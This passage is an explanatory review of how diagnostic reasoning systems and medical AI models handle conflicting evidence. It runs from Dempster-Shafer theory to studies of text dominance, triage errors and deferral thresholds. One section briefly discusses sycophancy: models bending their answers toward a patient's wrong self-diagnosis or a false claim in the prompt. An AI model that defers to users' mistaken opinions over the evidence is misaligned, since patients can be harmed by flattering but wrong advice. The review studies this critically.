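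Agreement between some findings can also cancel out a conflict between others in the score. Kim and Valtorta, in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, built a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer. It associates a breast lump mostly with women and diabetes mostly with men, so a patient with both has a conflict score of about 0.46, where a positive score indicates conflict. Either cancer can make the X-ray abnormal, so an abnormal X-ray fits both of the other findings, and the score for all three falls to −0.77. A system that checked only this total would miss the conflict. The original score compares the findings with what would be expected if they were unrelated. Kim and Valtorta instead compared them with a simplified network that links every finding directly to the cancers, which gave a positive score of about 0.5, but they hadn't yet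 tried this on realistic networks.

### Zadeh's two doctors

*Dempster-Shafer theory* is an alternative to ordinary probability that represents ignorance explicitly. Arthur Dempster introduced its rule for combining evidence, and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in a 1976 book. The theory lets a source assign belief to a set of diagnoses as well as to a single one. For example, a doctor who has some evidence for pneumonia and no other evidence might assign 0.7 to pneumonia and 0.3 to "any of the possible diagnoses", without having to divide the 0.3 among particular diseases.

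Dempster's rule combines two sources as follows:

1. Multiply each belief from one source by each belief from the other.
2. Give each product to the diagnoses that both beliefs allow.
3. If they have no diagnosis in common, discard the product. The total discarded, *K*, measures the conflict.
4. Divide what remains by 1 − *K*, so that the beliefs add up to 1 again.

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, objected to the last step with an example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

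| | B: concussion, 0.99 | B: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: meningitis, 0.99** | 0.9801, discarded | 0.0099, discarded |
| **A: tumour, 0.01** | 0.0099, discarded | 0.0001, tumour |

The discarded products add up to 0.9999. The only remaining product is 0.0001, for a tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. Under the rule, the patient therefore certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if all three diagnoses were equally likely at first and each doctor's figures represented independent evidence.

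One reply is that the example misrepresents what the doctors believe. Doctor A gives concussion a belief of exactly zero, which rules it out however strong the other evidence is. If each doctor instead moves 0.01 of belief from their favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, the combined belief in a tumour falls from 100% to 0.5%, and meningitis and concussion each get 49.7%. Software should therefore almost never assign a diagnosis a belief of exactly zero.

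R Project's *Zadeh Example* takes a related approach, following Rolf Haenni's 2005 defence of the rule. It treats the doctors as having considered different lists of diseases and assumes only that at least one doctor is right. This gives a belief of 0.98 in "meningitis or concussion", with no preference between the two. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unanswered. That is true, but the modified version is probably closer to what two real doctors would mean.

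Another reply is that Dempster's rule assumes completely reliable sources, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains, and two doctors who rule out each other's diagnosis can't both be completely reliable. Suppose each doctor is 90% reliable. Discounting then multiplies every belief by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "any of the three". Dempster's rule now gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%, leaving 5% uncommitted.

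*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting as an ad hoc repair if people apply it only after getting an absurd answer. That criticism is fair when someone picks 90% because it avoids the tumour diagnosis, but weaker when error rates are available in advance, as they are for some oximeters.

Other rules keep the conflict instead of removing it by division. One transfers the 0.9999 to "any of the three", which leaves the diagnosis almost completely unknown. Another keeps it as a separate quantity, which can mean that a source is wrong or that the true diagnosis isn't on the list. Neither result identifies the patient's condition, but both are clear reasons for a system to defer to a clinician.

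Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the argument with an electrical circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They used a version of the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, and represented each doctor by currents through three lights, one per diagnosis. With both doctors' halves of the circuit on, about 45% of the current went to meningitis, 45% to concussion and 10% to the tumour. They concluded that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature. But the circuit was bound to produce an average because currents add, so the result doesn't show that doctors should average their diagnoses. If two independent tests each raise the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 90%, averaging them still gives 90%, although two separate confirmations should make us more confident than one.

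Much of the argument is about when the rule applies. Shafer, in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, stresses that it requires entirely distinct bodies of evidence. His critics complained that he offered only intuition for judging this, while probability theory defines independence. Shafer replied that Bayesian updating needs the same intuitive judgement, because the mathematics can't determine whether its assumptions fit the case. For example, someone has to know whether a nurse's note and a patient's own message came from the same conversation before treating them as distinct evidence.

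### Neural networks that combine several inputs

A neural network usually learns how much influence to give each input during training, instead of using explicit likelihood ratios or reliability figures. A typical design converts each input, such as a scan or a set of blood results, into a list of numbers, joins the lists and calculates a prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, so if the oximeters in the training data were usually right, normal readings will probably have a lot of influence on the prediction. Some designs recalculate the weighting for each patient, but they still learn how to do this from whichever cases were common in training. If a hospital changes its oximeters, a neural network has no single number that a designer can replace, unlike a system based on Bayes' rule, where the designer can replace one likelihood ratio.

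Some researchers have added Dempster-Shafer theory to such networks. *ProMUSE* (2026), a system for classifying Alzheimer's disease, calculates beliefs and an uncertainty for each type of input, then computes a conflict coefficient, the same quantity as *K*. *Multimodal Medical Image Classification via Synergistic Learning Pre-training* (2025) applies a similar method to two kinds of stomach endoscopy image.

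The fused uncertainty in these methods needs careful reading. Suppose that a scan and a memory test point in opposite directions:

| Source | Alzheimer's | Healthy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Memory test | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The conflict coefficient is 0.50, yet the combined uncertainty is lower than that of either source. If both had favoured Alzheimer's equally, the uncertainty would have been 0.05, so the conflict raises it, as described for ProMUSE, but only slightly. Uncertainty here means a lack of evidence, and two contradictory results still count as plenty of evidence. A system that deferred only when this uncertainty was high would not refer the case to a clinician.

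The conflict coefficient may be a better warning. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy was substantially lower when the total conflict exceeded 0.4. That system recognises emotions, so the cutoff has no medical meaning, but the same relationship would be easy to test on patients.

*OA-MAP* (2026), which predicts how knee osteoarthritis will progress, makes a separate prediction from each type of input and compares them in pairs. If two predictions fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, their conflict is the difference between their scores. The system then averages this conflict with two other scores, one for how close the predictions are to the cutoff and one for weak or conflicting research literature. This average can hide a large conflict. For example, an invented case with a conflict of 0.85 and other scores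 of 0.15 and 0.20 has an overall uncertainty of 0.40, the same as a case with no conflict and other scores of 0.80 and 0.40. A clinician would want to check the inputs in the first case, but the inputs in the second may be fine.

*EnTrust* (Mahapatra, Das and colleagues, 2026) keeps disagreement between scans visible by mapping it. Its network outlines tumours and other structures in medical images. It divides the information from several types of scan into what they share, what only one of them contains, and where they conflict. It then generates several possible outlines, which should differ most where the scans disagree, and uses the conflict map to help estimate how likely the result is to be wrong at each point.

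They tested it on four datasets and compared its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with that of four other methods:

| Images | Test cases | EnTrust | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, four types of MRI | 126 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| Heart structures, two types of MRI | 15 | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| Brain lesions, CT and MRI | 66 | 0.075 | 0.120 |
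| Head and neck tumours, CT and PET | 34 | 0.070 | 0.110 |

The reduction is between 36 and 40% on every dataset. Removing only the conflict component worsened the outlines and the calibration, suggesting that the disagreement contained useful information. But the inputs were all images, and two scans can differ without either being wrong, since one type of MRI may highlight leaky blood vessels and another the swelling around them. The uncertainty was also concentrated at the edges of tumours, where almost any method would be unsure. Mahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that studies with radiologists are still needed to establish whether the maps are useful for more than pointing out those edges.

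## What current models do when their inputs conflict

EnTrust has a component for disagreement between scans. General-purpose models that accept both text and images, called *vision-language models*, have no such component, so researchers have to give them conflicting inputs to find out which one affects the output more.

### Swapped text

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital database. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers first gave the models each X-ray with the patient's own clinical text and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal. They then replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, so a normal X-ray might come with a description of fluid. In a separate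 test, they kept the text and replaced the X-ray.

| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text swapped | X-ray swapped | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Each figure is the share of answers that match the original diagnosis. When the X-ray is swapped, the text still gives the original diagnosis, so a high score in that column means the model followed the text. This tendency to follow written input when an image or measurement contradicts it is called *text dominance*.

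The scores are close to what a model would get if it never received the X-ray. Such a model would score 0.83 with matching inputs, 0.83 with the X-ray swapped, and 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 with the text swapped. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.83, 0.82 and 0.17. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can get some information from an X-ray, since they scored 0.67 and 0.68 with the image alone. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

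Telling the models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference. Medical training didn't reliably help either, and MedGemma did better with the text alone than with both inputs.

An earlier study, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in six open models tested on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans from a glaucoma dataset. Swapping the text pushed many models' performance well below chance, while swapping the image changed it little. The gap between the two effects was smaller for one of the two medically trained models.

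The newer models don't follow all conflicting text, though. Another part of the 2026 study kept the current text and X-ray matched but added up to five older reports that pointed the other way, such as a normal knee X-ray for a patient whose chest X-ray was abnormal. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray. With all five added, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85. GPT-5 wrote the older reports, and real ones may mislead the models more.

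### When following the text is reasonable

However, the text may have contained the answer. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in some places as the radiologist's report and in others as the clinical history. A history such as "cough, possible pneumonia" shouldn't let a model classify 83% of X-rays correctly without the image, so a lot of the text probably described what a radiologist had seen. The scoring labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports. If a radiologist has already written "large pleural effusion", a model that agrees isn't making an obvious mistake.

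Bayes' rule supports the objection. Suppose the text is right 83% of the time and the model's own reading of the image 67% of the time, with independent errors and equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. The text then has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, and the image reading has one of 0.67/0.33, or about 2.0. When they disagree, the odds favour the text by 4.9/2.0, or about 2.4 to 1. The text then has a 71% chance of being right, so a model that had to choose one answer should always choose the text.

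But the model in this calculation would still give its answer only a 71% probability, so it should treat the case as uncertain. The experiment couldn't show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro were uncertain, because the instructions allowed only "Yes" or "No". A radiologist who received a clear X-ray with a report of a large effusion would suspect that the report belonged to another patient.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often the wrong text would mislead a model in a hospital, since all the swapped text was misleading. If one X-ray in 500 had the wrong patient's text attached, GPT-5's average accuracy would fall from 83% to about 82.9%. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal such a small drop, even though the patients with the wrong text would usually get the wrong answer.

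A more common problem is that the model's answer adds little to what the doctor already has. An answer that mostly repeats the report can't be used to check it, and checking the report is one of the main reasons to give the model the image.

### Adding a false claim to a marked image

In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested FundusExpert-1B, a small model trained on eye images, on 100 photographs of the retina. Half showed a haemorrhage and half showed drusen (yellow deposits), and the model had to choose between the two. To make the image harder to overlook, the researchers used commercial software to outline the actual finding. They then added a sentence that named either the right finding or the wrong one.

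| What the model received | Haemorrhages recognised (of 50) | Drusen recognised (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 17 | 41 | 58% |
| Photograph with outline | 28 | 47 | 75% |
| Outline and a true sentence | 36 | 49 | 85% |
| Outline and a false sentence | 13 | 33 | 46% |
| False sentence, with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 32 | 36% |

The false sentence lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points compared with the outline alone. In the last row, accuracy fell when the model had to describe the visible lesions step by step before answering, even though this might have given it a chance to correct the error. Park and Park suggest that the model produced a description to fit the false sentence.

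Even a general description in the prompt of what drusen look like, with no suggestion that this patient had them, reduced the share of haemorrhages the model recognised from 34% to 22%.

The objection about reports is weaker here, because the false sentence was a bare assertion and the outline marked the right place. But the test used one model with about a billion parameters, the model recognised haemorrhages poorly even without the false sentence, and nobody checked the software's outlines against an expert's. The result for step-by-step reasoning may well not apply to much larger models trained to reason.

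### Similar patients with different diagnoses

Text dominance can't explain errors on data that contain no narrative. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on structured intensive care records, with no images, notes or self-report. Each record listed up to 448 values from the patient's first 24 hours, including vital signs, blood results, severity scores and known conditions. The model had to decide whether the patient had a particular disease, one of 200 in the test.

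For each disease, the researchers found the 20 values that best separated patients with it from patients without it. They used these values to match patients who had the disease with very similar patients who didn't, and to match patients who shared the disease but were otherwise very different. These pairs test whether a model can find the few values that should decide a case when most of the others suggest a different answer. That skill is related to handling contradictions within one patient, though the pairs don't test this directly.

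GPT-4o answered correctly for 68% of the similar patients, but it got both patients right in only 37% of pairs. Flipping a coin would get 50% of patients and 25% of pairs right, and always answering "no" would get 50% of patients and no pairs right.

If both of GPT-4o's figures cover the same pairs, it was right about exactly one patient in about 62% of pairs and wrong about both in about 1%. One patient in each pair has the disease and the other doesn't, so being right about exactly one means giving both the same answer. GPT-4o therefore didn't distinguish between the two patients in most pairs.

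| Model | Similar patients, correct | Similar pairs, both correct | Patients with the disease recognised | Patients without it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 50% | 85% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 60% | 33% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 31% | 35% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 20% | 36% | 80% |

The last two columns cover the whole test. All 13 models were much better at recognising when a disease was absent than when it was present. When the evidence is mixed, this bias produces missed diagnoses. In pairs of patients who had the same disease but looked different, GPT-4o recognised it in both only 30% of the time.

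The researchers also sorted the models' 128,904 wrong answers by their accompanying explanations. In 34%, the explanation covered individual findings but didn't connect those that were important in combination. In another 20%, it mentioned an important test result that had no effect on the answer.

Some of the missed diagnoses were probably impossible to make from the test's data. Some of the diseases, such as sleep disorders and degeneration of the neck vertebrae, barely affect vital signs or blood tests. The test also takes its diagnoses from codes for the whole stay, so some patients may have developed the disease after the first 24 hours. Three doctors agreed that the values were sufficient for diagnosis, but they had contributed to the study and checked the selected values for only five of the 200 diseases.

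For two of the 13 models, the published share of dissimilar pairs in which the model diagnosed both patients correctly is higher than the share of patients it diagnosed correctly, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same patients. The bias towards "disease absent" appears in every model and is probably real, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Findings that are absent

A model can also misread a single finding. "No chest pain" contains the words "chest pain", and a system that gives too little weight to the "no" will draw the wrong conclusion. Whether a finding is present or absent is called its *polarity*, which matters here because many contradictions involve a denial.

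Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, looked for such mistakes in five small open models. They split each patient's information into separate findings, showed the model different combinations of them, and recorded how far each diagnosis led or trailed its closest rival. For two findings *a* and *b*, their joint effect is:

$$I(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

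Here *v* is the log-probability of the diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. Suppose *v* for pneumonia is 0 with neither finding, 1 with fever alone, 1 with cough alone and 3 with both. The joint effect is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the two findings together support pneumonia more than the sum of their separate effects.

Most of the joint effects made medical sense. On 500 computer-generated patients, about 43% of their total strength came from findings that supported competing diagnoses, and 37% from findings that properly supported the same one. Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strong effects without knowing which model had produced them. They rated 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. None of the 40 effects between competing findings was rated invalid, which suggests that even small models often handle conflicting evidence sensibly.

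All 11 invalid effects were among the 20 sampled effects that involved absent findings. For example, "no recent travel" raised support for an asthma attack and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The absence of peeling skin supported influenza.

This flaw is real but apparently small. Misused absent findings made up only 1 to 3% of the total strength in each model, and the reviewers' sample deliberately included many suspicious cases, so 11 in 130 isn't an error rate. Deleting findings also caused part of the effect. When Liao and colleagues replaced a hidden finding with "not specified" instead, all five models produced fewer suspicious effects. The largest model has about eight billion parameters, and the results don't show whether larger ones make the same mistakes.

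### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026, the month OpenAI launched its consumer health service ChatGPT Health, a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The researchers wrote messages that read as if a patient had typed them, based on 39 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that also included measurements and examination findings. The team wrote 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned a barrier to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms, for a total of 1,248 messages.

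ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case, using clinical guidelines. The main analysis covered 960 of the messages, half of which had a single correct level. For those, the share of correct recommendations was:

| Correct level | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
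|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 66% | 5% |
| Doctor within weeks | 97% | 89% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 86% | 68% |
| Emergency department | 44% | 53% |

Measurements greatly improved ChatGPT Health's advice for patients who could safely stay at home. Without them, it sent almost all of these patients to a doctor. In emergencies, measurements didn't help and may have made the advice slightly worse.

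The service recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to two emergency scenarios: 28 of 32 for an asthma attack and 5 of 32 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in people with diabetes. In a separate set of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, it recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Across all six scenarios, the failure rate was 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which scenarios were tested.

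The asthma scenario does contain a conflict between reassuring signs and worrying measurements. A 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler have helped only partly. The oxygen saturation is 93 to 94%, the patient can breathe out at only about 60% of their best speed, and the blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Carbon dioxide usually falls in an asthma attack because people breathe faster, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and its explanations repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and to breathe without straining the neck muscles. Triage scales avoid this mistake because a reassuring sign doesn't override a red flag.

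However, the version without measurements had the same "emergency" label, and ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 15 of 16 responses. That version's template omits vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results, which the researchers cite as evidence of impending respiratory failure. It's harder to fault the advice when the decisive facts are missing, although a careful service could still have sent the patient to emergency care.

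The ketoacidosis case is also borderline. The study's supplement states that the patient's results meet the American Diabetes Association's criteria, but they narrowly miss the cutoffs in the 2024 international consensus, which requires a ketone level of 3.0 and either a pH below 7.3 or a bicarbonate below 18. The patient's ketone level is 2.8, the pH is 7.31 and the bicarbonate is exactly 18. But one of the failed responses described the pattern as most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis and still advised waiting for a doctor's appointment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the same mismatch in an asthma response, which identified early signs of respiratory failure and then advised against going straight to hospital. As in SUP-MIMIC, the explanation contained the important finding, but the final answer didn't reflect it.

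### The effect of the answer format

One reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the test's format contributed to the failures. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a single letter, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. A real user could answer follow-up questions, and real advice can include conditions such as "go now if the inhaler stops working".

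To separate the effects, the reply reports rerunning all 60 main vignettes on six frontier models in four formats, including the original prompt, the same wording without the forced answer, and a clinician-checked version rewritten in a patient's style. It also reports that, in open models, internal features that respond to medical content were active during the patient's story but inactive when the model chose an answer letter.

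This could explain why some explanations were better than the letters that followed them. It isn't the full reason, because ChatGPT Health wrote its explanation before choosing the letter, and many explanations already recommended "prompt" evaluation rather than an emergency visit. A ban on questions also matters especially for contradictions, since asking again is often the best way to resolve one.

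### When someone plays the symptoms down

In half of the messages, someone made a statement minimising the patient's symptoms. The statement had a clear effect only in borderline cases, for which the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the statement and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

Few of these shifts can have been dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the levels of urgency that the physicians accepted. In the clear-cut urgent cases, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency slightly less often with the bystander's statement (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore shows that a bystander's opinion can change the service's recommendation in a borderline case, but not that it can make the service underestimate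 an obvious emergency.

### The crisis message

ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show details of a suicide helpline when someone is at high risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without laboratory results and vital signs.

| Scenario | Message shown, with results | Message shown, without results |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts with an identified method | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
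| Thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Passive thoughts in worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios together | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the first scenario, adding the results removed the message every time. This is alarming, because a blood test is almost no help in predicting whether someone will attempt suicide. But in the second scenario, adding similar results made the message appear more often. The study doesn't establish why, and the figures don't show that laboratory results generally suppress the message.

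Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the totals look more erratic than inverted. The alert appeared in 17% of responses to scenarios with an identified method, 24% of those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of those with passive thoughts. Two of the three scenarios with an identified method never triggered it. The written advice may still have been sound when the alert was missing, since ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in only 1 of 64 responses to the clear-cut psychiatric cases.

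### Clinicians' text and patients' words

These experiments used quite different kinds of words and measurements:

| Experiment | Words | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Clinicians' text from real records | Real X-rays |
| Retinal photographs | One sentence by the researchers | Real photographs with an outline |
| SUP-MIMIC | None | Real intensive care values |
| Evidence audit, main dataset | Symptoms and history of generated patients | None |
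| ChatGPT Health | Patient-style messages by the researchers | Invented values, typed into the message |

The strongest evidence for text dominance therefore comes from clinicians' text, which often contains the diagnosis. Patients rarely describe their own X-rays. A message that mentions only a cough contains less information about the image, so a model should rely more on the image. It is not yet known whether current models do this, and the retinal study gives reason to doubt it, because a single unsupported sentence misled the model.

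Text dominance also concerns a conflict between text and an image. An oximeter reading or a potassium level usually reaches a language model as text, so text dominance doesn't predict whether the model will give more weight to the patient's words or the number. In the ChatGPT Health test, the numbers raised the rate of correct advice for people who could stay at home from 5% to 66%. This suggests a different danger from the one in the X-ray experiments. A model might give too much weight to a normal oxygen reading when the patient is breathless. Nobody has tested that directly by changing a single reading from normal to abnormal while keeping the patient's description the same.

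### Patients who diagnose themselves

Language models tend to agree with opinions their users express, which researchers call *sycophancy*, so a patient's wrong self-diagnosis, such as "it's only a pulled muscle", might change the model's answer. Existing experiments test this only indirectly.

In Shen and colleagues' small test, patients offered their own reassuring explanations, but the models had instructions to look for contradictions, which makes it easiest to disagree with a patient. The minimising statements in the ChatGPT Health test are closer to ordinary use, and they influenced only borderline cases.

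The evidence audit offers a hint that a disease's name can have a strong effect by itself. Some of its patients had a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. In one case with the model Qwen, removing that history cut the diagnosis's lead by 9.5, a factor of about 13,000 in natural logarithms, but the diagnosis stayed in first place. In a case with BioMistral, the lead fell by 6.1 and a different diagnosis moved into first place. Family history is relevant to this disease, so some effect is appropriate, but probably not one that large.

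A direct test would give a model the same symptoms and measurements three times, once with no self-diagnosis from the patient, once with a correct one and once with a wrong one. The test needs the correct one because patients are often right. Someone who has had three kidney stones is a good judge of whether she has a fourth, and a model that ignored her opinion would also be making a mistake.

### Confidence during a conflict

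A system could still handle conflicts safely if its confidence fell whenever its inputs disagreed, because it could then pass those cases to a clinician. In the 2025 swapping experiments, Restrepo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no". Swapping the text made calibration worse, so the models were often confident in wrong answers. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

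Asking a chatbot to rate its confidence may not help either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high". The chatbots assigned too little urgency to 23 emergencies, all with "high" confidence, so a rule that deferred to a clinician whenever confidence was below "high" would have caught none of them.

The SUP-MIMIC results are more encouraging. The models gave their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and GPT-4o gave a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 83% of the time. The scores were therefore informative, even though the default cutoff of 0.5 missed too many diagnoses. Yu and colleagues found that the rates of missed diagnoses and false positives became equal at cutoffs between 0.43 and 0.48, depending on the model. For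 GPT-4o, this raised the share of sick patients recognised from 52% to 65%. Because the error rates are equal, about 35% of patients without the disease would be told they had it, up from about 15%.

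## Setting the threshold for acting, asking again or deferring

The cutoffs that Yu and colleagues calculated make missed diagnoses and false positives equally frequent, but they don't account for how much harm each mistake does. Missing a heart attack is usually far worse than sending a healthy person to a doctor. A deferral threshold that takes this into account needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the patient is seriously ill.
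- *L* is the harm of missing a serious illness.
- *r* is the cost of a referral, including the clinician's time and the patient's trouble.
- *m* is the chance that the clinician misses the illness too.

If the system reassures the patient, the expected harm is *pL*. If it defers, the cost is *r* for certain, plus *pmL* for the cases that the clinician misses. Deferral is better when *r* + *pmL* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

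$$p > \frac{r}{L(1-m)}$$

Suppose *L* is 100 points of harm, *r* is 5 and the clinician never misses anything. The threshold is then 5%, which means one missed illness counts as much as 20 referrals. The breathless patient with a normal oximeter reading has a 4.5% probability of serious illness, so the system reassures her. If the oximeter reads too high on her skin and misses twice as many seriously ill people, her probability is 8.7% and the system refers her. Her symptoms and reading are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how far the designers trust the oximeter. Even a 4.3% chance that the oximeter always shows a normal value would bring her to the threshold.

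Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm on average. At 4.5%, reassurance carries an average harm of 4.5 points and referral 5, so the choice hardly matters. At 8.7%, reassuring her does 3.7 points more harm on average than referring her.

The threshold rises when the clinician is less reliable, to 6.25% if *m* is 20% and to 10% if *m* is 50%. The system then sends fewer patients to the doctor, because an appointment is less useful when the doctor is more likely to miss the illness. A clinic with this problem needs a better test or a specialist.

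The formula also treats "serious illness" as one condition. If several are possible, the system should multiply each one's probability by its harm and add the results. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of a clot with a harm of 200 and a 3% chance of pneumonia with a harm of 40. The total is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 points, which just justifies a referral with a burden of 5 points, although neither condition would justify it alone.

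Patients don't always follow advice to see a doctor. If only half go, the harm avoided and the cost of appointments both halve, so the threshold stays the same. But the average benefit of advising the patient with an 8.7% risk to go falls from 3.7 points to 1.8. A system that books the appointment itself may therefore do more good than one with a better threshold.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers worked out a similar rule for machines that recognise patterns. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when such a machine should reject a case instead of classifying it, and how the error rate falls as the reject rate rises. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern notation. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should reject a case when:

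$$\max_z P(z \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

Here *x* is the evidence and *z* is a possible answer. With *c* = 0.05, the system answers only when it is more than 95% sure. For a choice between "ill" and "well", it therefore defers at any probability of illness from 5% to 95%. The lower limit is still 5% because 0.05 to 1 is the same ratio as 5 to 100.

The upper limit matters when the system can also act on a positive diagnosis, for example by calling an ambulance. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state that when mistakes differ in severity, a system should abstain if even the best available answer has a higher expected harm than abstaining. If an unnecessary ambulance counts as 20 points of harm, the system should reassure the patient when the probability of the condition is below 5%, defer between 5% and 75%, and call the ambulance above 75%.

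In the invented figures for 10,000 patients, lowering the threshold finds more illnesses but leads to more referrals. At a threshold of 20%, the AI refers only the breathless patients with low readings. Lowering it to 5% adds everyone else with a low reading and leads to about six extra referrals for each extra illness found. If missing an illness is as bad as making 20 referrals, this is clearly worthwhile. Lowering the threshold again to 4% adds all the breathless patients with normal readings, but it isn't quite worthwhile because it leads to about 22 extra referrals for each extra illness found.

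*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system's confidence scores are true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says those probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. Suppose a system assigns every breathless patient with a normal reading a 4.5% risk, but the oximeters are biased and the true risk is 8.7%. Among 10,000 patients, the system would reassure 162 seriously ill people in this group, rather than the 81 its estimates predict. A carefully derived threshold can't correct this, because the error is in the estimated risk, *p*.

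### Repeating the measurement

The best response to a contradiction is often to gather more evidence rather than to reassure or refer the patient. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or test first. The doctor should withhold both the test and treatment if the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*, and test first if it is between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

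The same reasoning works if referral takes the place of treatment. The *value of information* is how much a new finding is expected to reduce harm by improving the decision. Suppose a nurse can measure the breathless patient's oxygen again with another oximeter, whose errors are independent of the first one's. As before, it gives a low reading in 73% of seriously ill people and 10% of others. Starting from her 4.5% risk:

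1. The second reading is low with a probability of 12.8%. Her risk rises to 25.7% and the system refers her, at a cost of 5.
2. The second reading is normal with a probability of 87.2%. Her risk falls to 1.4% and the system reassures her, with an expected harm of 1.4.
3. The average of these is about 1.9 points, compared with 4.5 for reassuring her immediately. The value of the information is therefore about 2.7 points.

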